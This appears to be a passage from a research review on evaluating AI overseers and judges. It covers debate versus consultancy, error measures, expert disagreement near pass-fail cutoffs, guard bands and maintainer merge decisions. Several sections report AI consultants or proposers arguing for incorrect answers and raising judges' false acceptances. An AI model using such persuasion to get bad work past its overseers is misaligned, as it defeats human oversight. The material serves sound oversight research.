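Debate raised macro-F1 on three pairings and had no clear effect on the other two. The researchers put the gains at 7 to 16 points. The low end reflects a simpler judge prompt, which cut the gain on the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points because it improved the judge's performance under consultancy and left its performance under debate almost unchanged. With a stronger judge, the gain shrank to 3.3 points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

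On the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and false rejections stayed roughly flat. The drop in false acceptances understates the change, because most verdicts concern correct solutions, which a judge can't falsely accept. Among incorrect solutions alone, the share the judge accepted fell from about 49% to 22% with Gemini, from 70% to 47% with Opus, and from 61% to 33% with Qwen. For the Qwen pairing, *d*′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 and *c* rose from about −1.0 to −0.6, so debate made that judge both better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and less lenient.

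The researchers trace the difference between successful and unsuccessful pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge verified 82% of its correct verdicts for itself under consultancy and 31% under debate.

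Accuracy would have led to the same conclusion in the main comparison, where it rose by 7 to 11 points on the same three pairings. The choice of measure mattered in a side experiment, where a second consultant defended its own solution. For the smallest judge, this lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points (*p* = 0.003), while accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.087).

The study is good evidence that a debate experiment should look at more than accuracy. Each solution was inherently right or wrong, so the study isn't evidence about cutoffs. Elasky and colleagues leave work graded with rubrics to future research.

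### What the scores show and the verdicts don't

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports a real case of the hidden changes that Cole described. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether AI judges use the images they are given by altering each image so that the correct verdict changed, then checking whether the judge's verdict changed too. On 22 science questions, one judge's mean score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10, but its scores rarely crossed the cutoff, and the verdict-based measure was 0.00. When they compared the judge's scores for a sound explanation and one with a planted visual error, the judge scored the sound one higher every time. The sample is tiny, and the finding is a side note to their paper.

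Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reject judge accuracy for a different reason. They imagine a protocol in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. In their test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without checking anything.

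They propose measuring the protocol by what the AI gains from being truthful:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when that answer is true, and *p*(false) is the probability when it is false. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero. The measure is equivalent to a score for the judge's accuracy only when two identical AIs debate simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same exchange whichever side the AI takes.

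In a small demonstration with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate did best. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide without hearing any argument.

The measure doesn't show how much bad work the overseer accepts. A judge with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 gets the same 0.29 as one with 0.8 and 0.6, although the first is far more skeptical. The measure also requires questions with known answers and an AI that can argue convincingly for the wrong one. For graded work, an experimenter could ask an AI for a strong and a weak version of each output and compare the overseer's scores. But experts would have to confirm which version was better, and a model that does poor work on request may not fail the way an untrustworthy model would.

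### Balanced accuracy, ROC area and the two error rates

An experimenter who has only verdicts can use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer passes and the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. An overseer that passes everything or fails everything scores 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges. In one of their cases, about 8% of 1,000 AI responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. A had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.

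They prefer A because they want judges for comparing AI models. If one model breaks the rule 10 points more often than another, the measured gap will be about 6 points with A and about 5 with B. Someone who uses the judge to block individual responses might reasonably prefer B because it raises fewer false alarms.

Collot and colleagues also criticize macro-F1, because it changes with the share of acceptable outputs. Take a judge that always passes 90% of acceptable outputs and fails 60% of unacceptable ones. As the share of acceptable outputs rises from 50% to 90%, the judge's accuracy rises from 75% to 87%, its macro-F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.70, and its balanced accuracy stays at 75%. This dependence makes the gains on different pairings hard to compare, but it doesn't undermine the comparisons between debate and consultancy, which used the same problems for both.

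With graded work, balanced accuracy also changes with the pass share. In the table for a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 80% at a pass share of 50% to 73% at 95%. The fixed error rates in Collot and colleagues' argument don't hold for graded work, because when most outputs pass, the few that fail tend to lie just below the cutoff, where an overseer is most likely to miss them. Balanced accuracy also depends on leniency. In the leniency example, it falls from 69% to 67% and then to 58% as the overseer's cutoff drops, while discrimination stays the same.

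If the overseer gives scores, the experimenter can instead use the ROC area, which is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. In the leniency example, it is 0.76 at every overseer cutoff because it doesn't use that cutoff. For the same reason, an overseer with an excellent ROC area might still pass everything. The measure still needs a cutoff on the expert grades. For the ten outputs, the area is 0.95, 0.88 or 0.84, depending on whether the experts' cutoff is 3, 4 or 5.

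Reporting both error rates shows how much bad work the overseer accepts and how much good work it rejects. The drawback is that one rate often improves while the other gets worse. In the debate study, Opus 4.5 judged 119 puzzle solutions, once from the answer alone and once after reading the proposer's defense of it. The defense cut false rejections from 25 of 72 correct solutions to 3, but raised false acceptances from 19 of 47 incorrect solutions to 33. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, balanced accuracy hardly moved (62% to 63%), and *d*′ doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, though the second *d*′ estimate is shaky because it rests on three false rejections. Whether the defense appears to have helped the judge therefore depends on the measure, and a decision about using it would depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

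None of these remedies distinguishes near misses from serious errors. Suppose one overseer wrongly passes five outputs that experts graded 3, and another wrongly passes five that they graded 1. With a cutoff of 4, the two overseers can have the same error rates, balanced accuracy and ROC area. The experimenter would have to check the expert grades of the wrongly passed outputs to find the difference.

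## Outputs close to the cutoff

Suppose the cutoff is 4 and the overseer passes an output that an expert graded 3.8. The experimenter counts this as a false acceptance. But another expert might have graded the output 4.1, which would have made the decision count as correct. An error this close to the cutoff may therefore come from the expert's grade and not from the overseer.

Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different views about what makes work acceptable. More grading reduces mistakes but can't settle a difference of opinion.

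### How often error flips a verdict

In the earlier model, an expert's grade is the output's true quality *q* plus a measurement error. Suppose the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The verdict is wrong when the error carries the grade across the cutoff *c*, so it must point towards the cutoff and be larger than the distance between *q* and *c*. The chance of that is

Φ(−|*q* − *c*|/σ),

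where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. If one grader is wrong with probability *p*, two independent graders disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging four independent graders halves σ. The table uses a cutoff of 4 and an error of 0.4 points.

| True quality | One grader's verdict is wrong | Two graders disagree | Verdict from four averaged grades is wrong |
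|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.2 | 31% | 43% | 16% |
| 4.4 | 16% | 27% | 2% |
| 4.8 | 2% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The share of wrong verdicts in an experiment depends on how many outputs are close to the cutoff. Suppose true quality follows a normal curve centered on the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A single expert then gives the wrong verdict on 15% of outputs. Outputs within 0.4 points of the cutoff make up 38% of the total but account for 83% of the wrong verdicts.

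This limits binary accuracy. An overseer who knew the true quality of every output would agree with that expert only 85% of the time. An overseer exactly as good as the expert, with independent errors, would score 80%. A reader who saw "80% accurate" would probably not guess that the overseer was as good as the expert who wrote the reference.

### Whether middling work is harder to grade

The formula uses the same σ for every output. If graders also make larger errors on middling work, a cutoff in the middle of the scale is worse than the table suggests.

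AI graders seem to differ from experts more on partly correct answers than on very good or very bad ones. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, collected answers to two biology questions from 152 students, and an expert marked each answer on ten yes-or-no categories. On the first question, GPT-5.2 differed from the expert on an average of 1.1 categories for answers that had earned no marks, 3.0 for answers that had earned six, and 0.1 for perfect answers. A second human expert differed from the first on 0, 0.4 and 0.1 categories for the same scores. The second expert's largest average difference at any score on either question was 0.7.

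A smaller model that the researchers had trained on 669 marked answers did better than GPT-5.2, though it too was less accurate on answers with middling scores. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception on the second question, where it did worst on the answers that scored zero, differing on 5.6 categories. Each score level had only about 14 answers on average. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the total, so the verdicts would be less affected than these distances suggest. The second expert had worked with the first on earlier answers, which probably helped them agree.

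Graders also have trouble repeating in-between labels. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four AI graders twice on up to 427 answers to factual questions and checked how often the second run repeated each label from the first. "Cannot judge" and in-between labels such as "partial" repeated least often, while decisions between correct and incorrect were much more stable. Part of this difference is expected for rare labels, because a grader who gives a label to 5% of answers at random will repeat it only 5% of the time. The graders also used labels like "cannot judge" on only 9 to 28 answers each.

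In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) agreed less often with an AI judge after adding an in-between label. In each of the pilot's 30 cases, an AI answered a three-part question from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed on 28 (kappa 0.89). Mohammadi then added a label for answers that were right but went slightly beyond the material, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The two agreed on only 18 of 30 new parts (kappa 0.45), and on 20 of another 30 after Mohammadi clarified the rules (kappa 0.52).

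Mohammadi's breakdown of the twelve disagreements in the middle round is more useful than the kappas. Five were Mohammadi's own errors, four of them about refusals, which have nothing to do with the new label. Three were claims the judge had clearly missed, and only four were borderline. One person wrote the rules and did all the labelling, so the numbers are rough, but most of the disagreement in this sample was error that a second look could fix.

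Verdicts on small yes-or-no checks are more consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), an AI judge gave three independent verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. On medical questions, pairs of verdicts agreed 94.6% of the time overall and 90.5% of the time on criteria that between 10% and 90% of answers met. Disagreement nearly doubled on those criteria but stayed below 10%.

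### When experts hold different standards

The clearest example of disagreement that more grading won't remove comes from law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays from 0 to 10. They gave similar scores on ten essays. The other five answered a question whose official grading rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

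Candidates need roughly half marks to pass. If two examiners give an essay 7 and the third gives it 1.5, the average of 5.2 looks borderline, even though none of the examiners thinks the essay is. Adding more examiners would only give a better estimate of how many hold each view.

The researchers also gave the essays to 26 AI judges. On the disputed answers, 22 scored in or near the majority's range and none consistently scored in the minority's. An experimenter who treated the AI judges' agreement as settling the question would have missed a qualified examiner's reading. The sample is small, and only one examiner held the minority view. Still, larger studies have also found that qualified judges disagree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and each rejected about half of those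 the other accepted.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports systematic disagreement among experts, whose exact scores for business ideas often agreed no better than chance. The experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half. This could be an argument for pass–fail verdicts, but much of the apparent advantage may come from how the researchers measured agreement. For the top halves, they divided the number of ideas that both experts chose by the number that either chose. Two experts choosing their top halves at random would get about a third on this measure, whereas two experts scoring at random would get about zero on the measure used for exact scores.

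An experimenter can separate error from differing standards by having the same experts grade some outputs twice, some weeks apart and without seeing their first grades. If an expert's two grades for an output differ as much as different experts' grades do, error explains the disagreement. If each expert grades consistently but the experts differ from one another, they are applying different standards. Discussion can also expose plain mistakes, as it did for the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study.

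### Leaving out borderline outputs

The simplest remedy is to exclude borderline outputs from the accuracy calculation. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, asked four trained planners for the same 190 pass–fail verdicts. The planners split evenly on 26 of them, so the researchers checked their AI judge against the other 164.

Outputs that split the graders evenly have no majority verdict to compare with, but dropping them doesn't remove most borderline outputs. In the example above, four graders would split evenly only 27% of the time on an output of quality 4.2, and only 38% of the time even at exactly 4.0. The other borderline outputs stay in the data with majority verdicts that may be largely due to chance.

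Dropping a wide band has a bigger effect, and it makes the overseer look better even though its judgment hasn't changed. If an overseer's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the experts' grades and both cutoffs are at the median, its accuracy is 80%. Dropping the outputs whose expert grades fall in the middle half raises its accuracy on the rest to 93%. For an overseer with a correlation of 0.4, accuracy rises from 63% to 71%.

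Psychologists have long debated the same practice in studies of people, where they select participants with very high or very low test scores. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, accept one argument for it. If measuring the outcome is expensive, a researcher who can measure only 100 people will detect a relationship more easily by choosing them from the two ends of the scale. However, the resulting correlation is too high, often by a lot, so it can show that a relationship exists but not how strong it is.

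Researchers also lose the saving if they measure everyone and drop the middle afterwards, and dropping cases at that point usually makes a real relationship harder to detect. This applies to experimenters who have already collected the overseer's scores.

Preacher and colleagues also reject the argument that middle scores are too unreliable to keep. In their example of a 15-question test, reliability is 0.42 within the middle half of people and 0.35 within each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters raises it to 0.88, compared with 0.81 for everyone, but only because removing the middle makes the real differences between people larger while the errors stay about the same size. Their point concerns tests that add up many questions of moderate difficulty, so it doesn't contradict the finding that AI graders struggle with half-right answers. But higher reliability after dropping the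 middle isn't evidence that the dropped grades were bad.

The grades used to decide which outputs to drop are also noisy. In a simulation by Preacher and colleagues, two measurements of the same people had a correlation of 0.90. Of the people in the top or bottom quarter on the first measurement, 24% were in the middle half on the second. So some of the outputs that an experimenter drops as borderline will be clearly good or clearly bad.

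Dropping the middle scores can even create a false effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman had argued that comparing the top and bottom of a variable and omitting the middle does less damage than a median split. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, Gelman published an objection from McClelland, one of the critics of median splits in the consumer-psychology dispute. McClelland simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.5 and an outcome that depended on only one of them. After he omitted the middle of both variables, the analysis gave the irrelevant one a coefficient of 0.11 instead of zero. In an oversight experiment, omitting the middle could produce the same false preference for long outputs as splitting the grades in two.

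Omitting outputs close to the cutoff is reasonable when the question is whether an overseer can tell clearly good work from clearly bad work, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues asked about research proposals. The experimenter should then report the result as accuracy on clear cases and say how many outputs were left out. Omitting them is a poor choice for comparing protocols, because a critic's notes may help most with borderline outputs, and an unaided overseer already gets most of the easy ones right.

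### A third class and a second look

The experimenter can give borderline outputs their own class instead of dropping them. Suppose grades from 3.6 to 4.4 count as "borderline". An output of quality 4.2 then gets that label 62% of the time, passes 31% of the time and fails 7% of the time. Without the third class, it would fail 31% of the time.

The borderline class has its own cutoffs, and an output of quality 4.4 is about equally likely to pass or to count as borderline. Disagreements between neighboring labels lower agreement figures, as they did on the four-grade relevance scale. Feng and colleagues deal with this by giving easily confused labels similar scores. For example, when the available evidence is inconclusive, their grader gives 0.85 to an answer that is less precise than the reference and 0.6 to a partial one, so confusing the two changes the score by only 0.25.

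The label "borderline" also needs a clear meaning, because it could mean that the work is middling or that the grader couldn't tell. Of the answers that Feng and colleagues' graders marked "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct. Scoring these answers halfway up the scale, or dropping them, would make the AI's work look worse than it was.

If the borderline label means the judge was unsure, that is a good reason to have the output judged again. People seem to know when they are unsure. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of AI outputs. Their agreement, on a scale like kappa's, was 0.55 on the 41 pairs about which all three felt certain and 0.27 on the other 109. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting an AI grade the clear answers and having a person grade those it places in the middle.

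In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), three AI judges checked whether mathematics problems were acceptable. The researchers reviewed all 1,616 cases in which the judges disagreed and overturned the majority verdict in 26.2% of them. Many of the disputes were factual, such as a multiple-choice question with no correct option, so a careful reader could settle them.

Outputs very close to the cutoff need many graders. Bringing the error rate below 5% takes 11 independent graders for an output of quality 4.2 and 44 for one of 4.1. Adding graders helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four graders lowers the error rate for the 4.2 output only from 31% to 26%, and no number of graders can bring it below 24%.

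AI judges share mistakes, which is the subject of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Averaging repeated runs of one model removes its variation from run to run, which is considerable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one rating in five differed from the same judge's most frequent score. But Feng and colleagues point out that averaging does not remove systematic error. In their study, 26 correct answers were missing from the official list of accepted answers. Judges given only the list scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

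Rewriting the instructions may not help either. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

The choice of which outputs to regrade can also bias the result. If the experimenter regrades only those on which the overseer and the expert disagreed, the overseer's measured accuracy cannot go down, because nobody checks the outputs on which both were wrong. It is safer to regrade every output within a fixed distance of the cutoff, whatever the overseer's verdict.

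### Soft labels

If seven of ten experts pass an output, the majority verdict is a pass, but the soft label is 0.7. An overseer can then score 0.7 for passing the output and 0.3 for failing it, which is in each case the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen expert. The overseer therefore loses fewer points for going against a narrow majority than for making a clear mistake.

Soft labels also recover some of the information that a cutoff discards. If the cutoff is 4 and expert errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the expected share of experts who pass an output is 16% at quality 3.6, 50% at 4.0 and 84% at 4.4. These errors make experts disagree about outputs near the cutoff, so the share indicates how far an output is from it. The share gives little information farther away, since nearly all experts fail an output of quality 1 or 2.

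Estimating the share of experts who would pass an output takes many graders. With four experts, the estimate for an output of quality 4.2 has a standard error of 23 percentage points. The share also doesn't show whether disagreement comes from noise or differing standards. If two of three experts pass an output, it could be slightly above the cutoff, or the experts could have a standing dispute like that of the Thai examiners.

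To account for ambiguity, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, let graders select every verdict they find reasonable, so a grader can answer "yes", "no" or both. A grader forced to choose one has to resolve the ambiguity, and people and AI judges may resolve it differently. When the researchers chose among five AI judges of toxic comments, the judge they chose using the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity.

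An experimenter who needs a verdict can put a cutoff on the share of people who would apply a label, for example by treating a comment as toxic if at least half would call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues describe that cutoff as a policy decision. It is easier to explain than a cutoff of 4 on a quality scale, but the experimenter still has to choose it.

### Guard bands

Engineers face the same problem when they use an imperfect instrument to check whether a product meets a specification. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, from OIML, the international organization for legal measurement. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when a measured value is very close to the limit. One remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the limit the product must meet and the measurement at which the inspector accepts it.

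If a measurement *y* has standard uncertainty *u* and the product must reach at least *T*, the probability that it really does is

Φ((*y* − *T*)/*u*),

provided the inspector knew little about the product beforehand. For 95%, the bracket must be 1.64. With a cutoff of 4 and an error of 0.4, the experimenter would accept only outputs that graders score at least 4.66. An output whose true quality is exactly 4.0 then passes 5% of the time instead of 50%, and worse outputs pass less often.

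The guard band causes more false rejections. An output of quality 4.5 fails 66% of the time with the guard band and 11% without it. Averaging four graders' scores shrinks the margin and lowers the acceptance point from 4.66 to 4.33, so the same output fails 20% of the time. If a single expert grades in whole points, only a 5 passes with an acceptance point of 4.66.

The margin can also go the other way, when a wrong rejection or accusation would be worse. In the OIML guide's example, police with a radar that has a 2% error give a ticket in a 100 km/h zone only at 107 km/h or more, so they can be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. Similarly, an experimenter could count a false acceptance as clear only when the overseer passed an output that the expert graded 3.34 or lower. That count gives little information about borderline work, but very few of the cases in it could be due to measurement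 error.

The 5% is the chance of accepting an output of quality 4.0, not the share of accepted outputs that are unacceptable. That share depends on how good the AI's work is in general. Suppose its true quality averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Few outputs are then above 4, so a high grade is more likely to be an overestimate, and an output graded exactly 4.66 has an 18% chance of being unacceptable. To bring that chance down to 5%, the experimenter would have to raise the cutoff to 4.99.

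## When the pass–fail decision is what matters

Some work has to be either accepted or rejected. A maintainer, who is responsible for a software project's code, either merges a proposed change or sends it back. An editor releases a document or holds it. Someone supervising an AI agent lets it delete a folder or stops it. These people reasonably want to know how often the AI's work would pass, and they can't work that out from an average grade of 3.8.

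Even if the pass rate is the quantity to report, an experimenter can estimate it either by counting verdicts or by calculating it from grades. Doctors who want to know how many babies weigh less than 2,500 grams still measure each baby's weight.

### What maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader checks an AI's solution by running tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the projects would use the solutions that pass.

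Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without knowing which patches came from an AI. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. A small check of 27 problems found one where the tests had failed a valid patch.

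The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged, so the maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed.

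The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If so, about 58% of the test-passing AI patches were really mergeable. If the maintainers also accepted one in ten of the patches they should have rejected, the figure drops to about 51%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. That range would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

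The progress ratings suggest that many of the rejected human patches were borderline. The human patches averaged about 90% progress, and about 85% of them reached 80%. So the maintainers rated at least half of the human patches they rejected at 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that the last step before acceptance is partly subjective.

METR then repeated the analysis with a looser criterion, under which a patch passes if the maintainer rates its progress at 80% or more.

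| Criterion | Human patches that pass | Gap to automated grader, raw | Gap to automated grader, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer would merge | 68% | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| At least 80% progress | about 85% | 23.8 points | about 18 points |

The last figure follows from the others. Changing the criterion moves the raw gap by 11 points but the adjusted gap by only about 6, because a stricter criterion also fails more of the human patches. An oversight experimenter could make the same adjustment by mixing expert-made outputs in with the AI's and reporting the AI's pass rate relative to the experts'.

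The automated grader overstates the models' usefulness under either criterion. The evidence that this overstatement is growing is weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated pass rate, but the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. METR also warns that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

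Even here, where the merge decision is what matters, the merge rate left out useful information. It barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. METR could see this because the maintainers had recorded the reasons for their decisions.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, shows the same thing more starkly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's reviewers found that none of the 15 patches they read was mergeable as it stood. They estimated that the four patches that passed the tests would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. That estimate is rough, but a maintainer can do more with it than with a 0% merge rate, because repair time is a graded measure in a unit that matters to the person making the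 decision.

### A merge decision written down in advance

Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches is expensive, and their verdicts vary. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down beforehand what would make them refuse a patch. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and sorted their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

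One task asks for a new function through which the program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is identical today, but the warning would be split if somebody later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

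The maintainers also tested their pass–fail criteria before anyone used the rubric. Each wrote a deliberately lazy or wrong solution to check for false acceptances, then a valid but unusual one to check for false rejections. Experts could test blockers for a research plan or a software specification the same way.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has 43% more blocking criteria and larger tasks. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 28.

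Because a failing patch scores zero, the average score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the patches that pass, not the pass rate itself. A score of 45.5% could come from an agent that passes 50% of the time with patches averaging 91%, or from one that passes 65% of the time with patches averaging 70%. The score shows only that the pass rate is at least 45.5%. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem for the first version by reporting the pass rate separately.

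They also write that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. METR's results are a reason to check this against live decisions, since the maintainers in its study turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged. Some written criteria still depend on a cutoff. For code quality, a language model scores the patch, and the patch meets the criterion if its score reaches a threshold.

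### Cutoffs that come from costs

Blockers define which work is acceptable. An overseer who is unsure whether a piece of work is acceptable also needs a second cutoff, on the overseer's score, that sets how sure to be before passing it. This cutoff depends on how bad it is to pass unacceptable work compared with failing acceptable work.

Let *p* be the probability that an output is acceptable, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·C_FA, and failing it has an expected cost of *p*·C_FR. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever class has the lower expected cost. Here that means passing the output when

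*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the overseer should pass only outputs that are at least 80% likely to be acceptable. If the two errors are equally bad, 50% is enough.

The same rule can justify the width of a guard band. Demanding 95% certainty makes sense if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. With a cutoff of 4 and an expert error of 0.4 points, lowering that ratio to four moves the acceptance point from 4.66 to 4.34. If the AI's work averages only 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the acceptance point at a ratio of four rises to 4.63.

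Weighting the two kinds of error differently can also reverse the ranking of cutoffs by accuracy. With 80% of outputs acceptable, the overseer described earlier became more accurate as the cutoff dropped from 0.5 to 0 to −0.89. If a false acceptance counts as 4 and a false rejection as 1, the errors on 100 outputs total 49, 53 and 67 at those three cutoffs. The least accurate cutoff, 0.5, has the lowest total, and it is the best possible cutoff for these weights because an output scoring exactly 0.5 has an 80% chance of being acceptable.

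The overseer can often ask a person instead, especially when an agent is waiting for permission to act. Suppose that asking carries a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and always gives the right answer. The overseer should then let the action proceed when *p* is above 0.925, block it when *p* is below 0.3, and ask about everything in between. The losses also depend on the action. Deleting a temporary file is much less serious than deleting a customer database, so a single cutoff would be wrong for at least one of them. If the overseer reports a probability, whoever is responsible can apply the right cutoff to each action.

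Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, show the effect of moving a cutoff for this reason. They trained a model to predict which school test questions a testing programme would permanently reject, using 52,759 questions of which the programme had rejected 34%. With the usual cutoff of 0.5 on the predicted chance of rejection, the model caught 64% of the bad questions and passed 81% of the good ones. With a cutoff of 0.25, it caught 90% of the bad ones but passed only 42% of the good ones. They suggest that the lower cutoff may suit questions written by AI, where producing another question is much cheaper than having experts review a bad one.

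By their figures, out of 100 questions, the lower cutoff stops about 9 more bad ones and discards about 26 more good ones. It is worth using if letting a bad question through does more than about three times as much harm as discarding a good one. This comparison counts errors instead of relying on the model's 0.25, which isn't necessarily a true 25% chance of rejection because Maeda and Lu gave rejected questions extra weight in training.

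The right way to score an overseer also depends on what is known about how bad each kind of error is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends accuracy or net benefit when each decision is independent and the harm from each kind of error is fixed. Net benefit counts correct acceptances and subtracts false ones, weighted by how bad a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. When these harms are uncertain or variable, the paper recommends measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the overseer's probability and the outcome. Some decisions don't involve a fixed standard. A funder with money for ten proposals needs the best ten, whatever their grades, so the useful measure is how many of the overseer's top ten are good.

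### Standard-setting panels

The harm done by publishing a mediocre literature review is hard to quantify. Examination boards have a similar difficulty when they set the passing score for nurses or pilots, and they usually convene a panel of experts. Two of the procedures these panels commonly use would also work for graded AI outputs.

In the Angoff method, each panelist imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each test question correctly. A panelist's cutoff is the sum of these estimates, and the panel's cutoff is the average across panelists. For AI work, the questions could be the yes-or-no criteria of a rubric. Suppose a rubric for software specifications has ten criteria, and three panelists' estimates for a barely usable specification add up to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.3. The cutoff is then 6.8.

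In the borderline-group method, the panelists sort real outputs into clearly acceptable, borderline and clearly unacceptable, without knowing the scores. The cutoff is the median score of the borderline group. This method also works with a single overall grade, for which the Angoff method makes little sense because there are no separate items to estimate. It needs a fair number of borderline outputs, though. If there are 15 and their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the cutoff has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

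The borderline-group method seems the better choice for most oversight experiments, because experts who have never seen AI-written specifications may find it hard to imagine one that is barely usable. With either method, the cutoff is still a judgment. A panel's average can hide a disagreement like the one among the Thai bar examiners, where a cutoff halfway between the two views would match neither. The spread of the panelists' cutoffs is therefore worth reporting, and it also gives a sensible range over which to repeat the analysis. With panelists' cutoffs at 6.2 and 7.3, few readers would object to leaving out 4.

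### Estimating the pass rate from grades

An experimenter who has a cutoff still doesn't have to turn each grade into a verdict and count. If the grades are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass share at a cutoff *c* is

Φ((μ − *c*)/σ).

Suissa proposed a method of this kind in 1991. Every grade helps to estimate μ and σ, including grades far from the cutoff, so the estimate needs fewer outputs. The next table gives the standard error of the pass share for 100 outputs under each method, in percentage points.

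| True pass share | Counting verdicts | Calculating from grades | Graded outputs equivalent to 100 counted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 64 |
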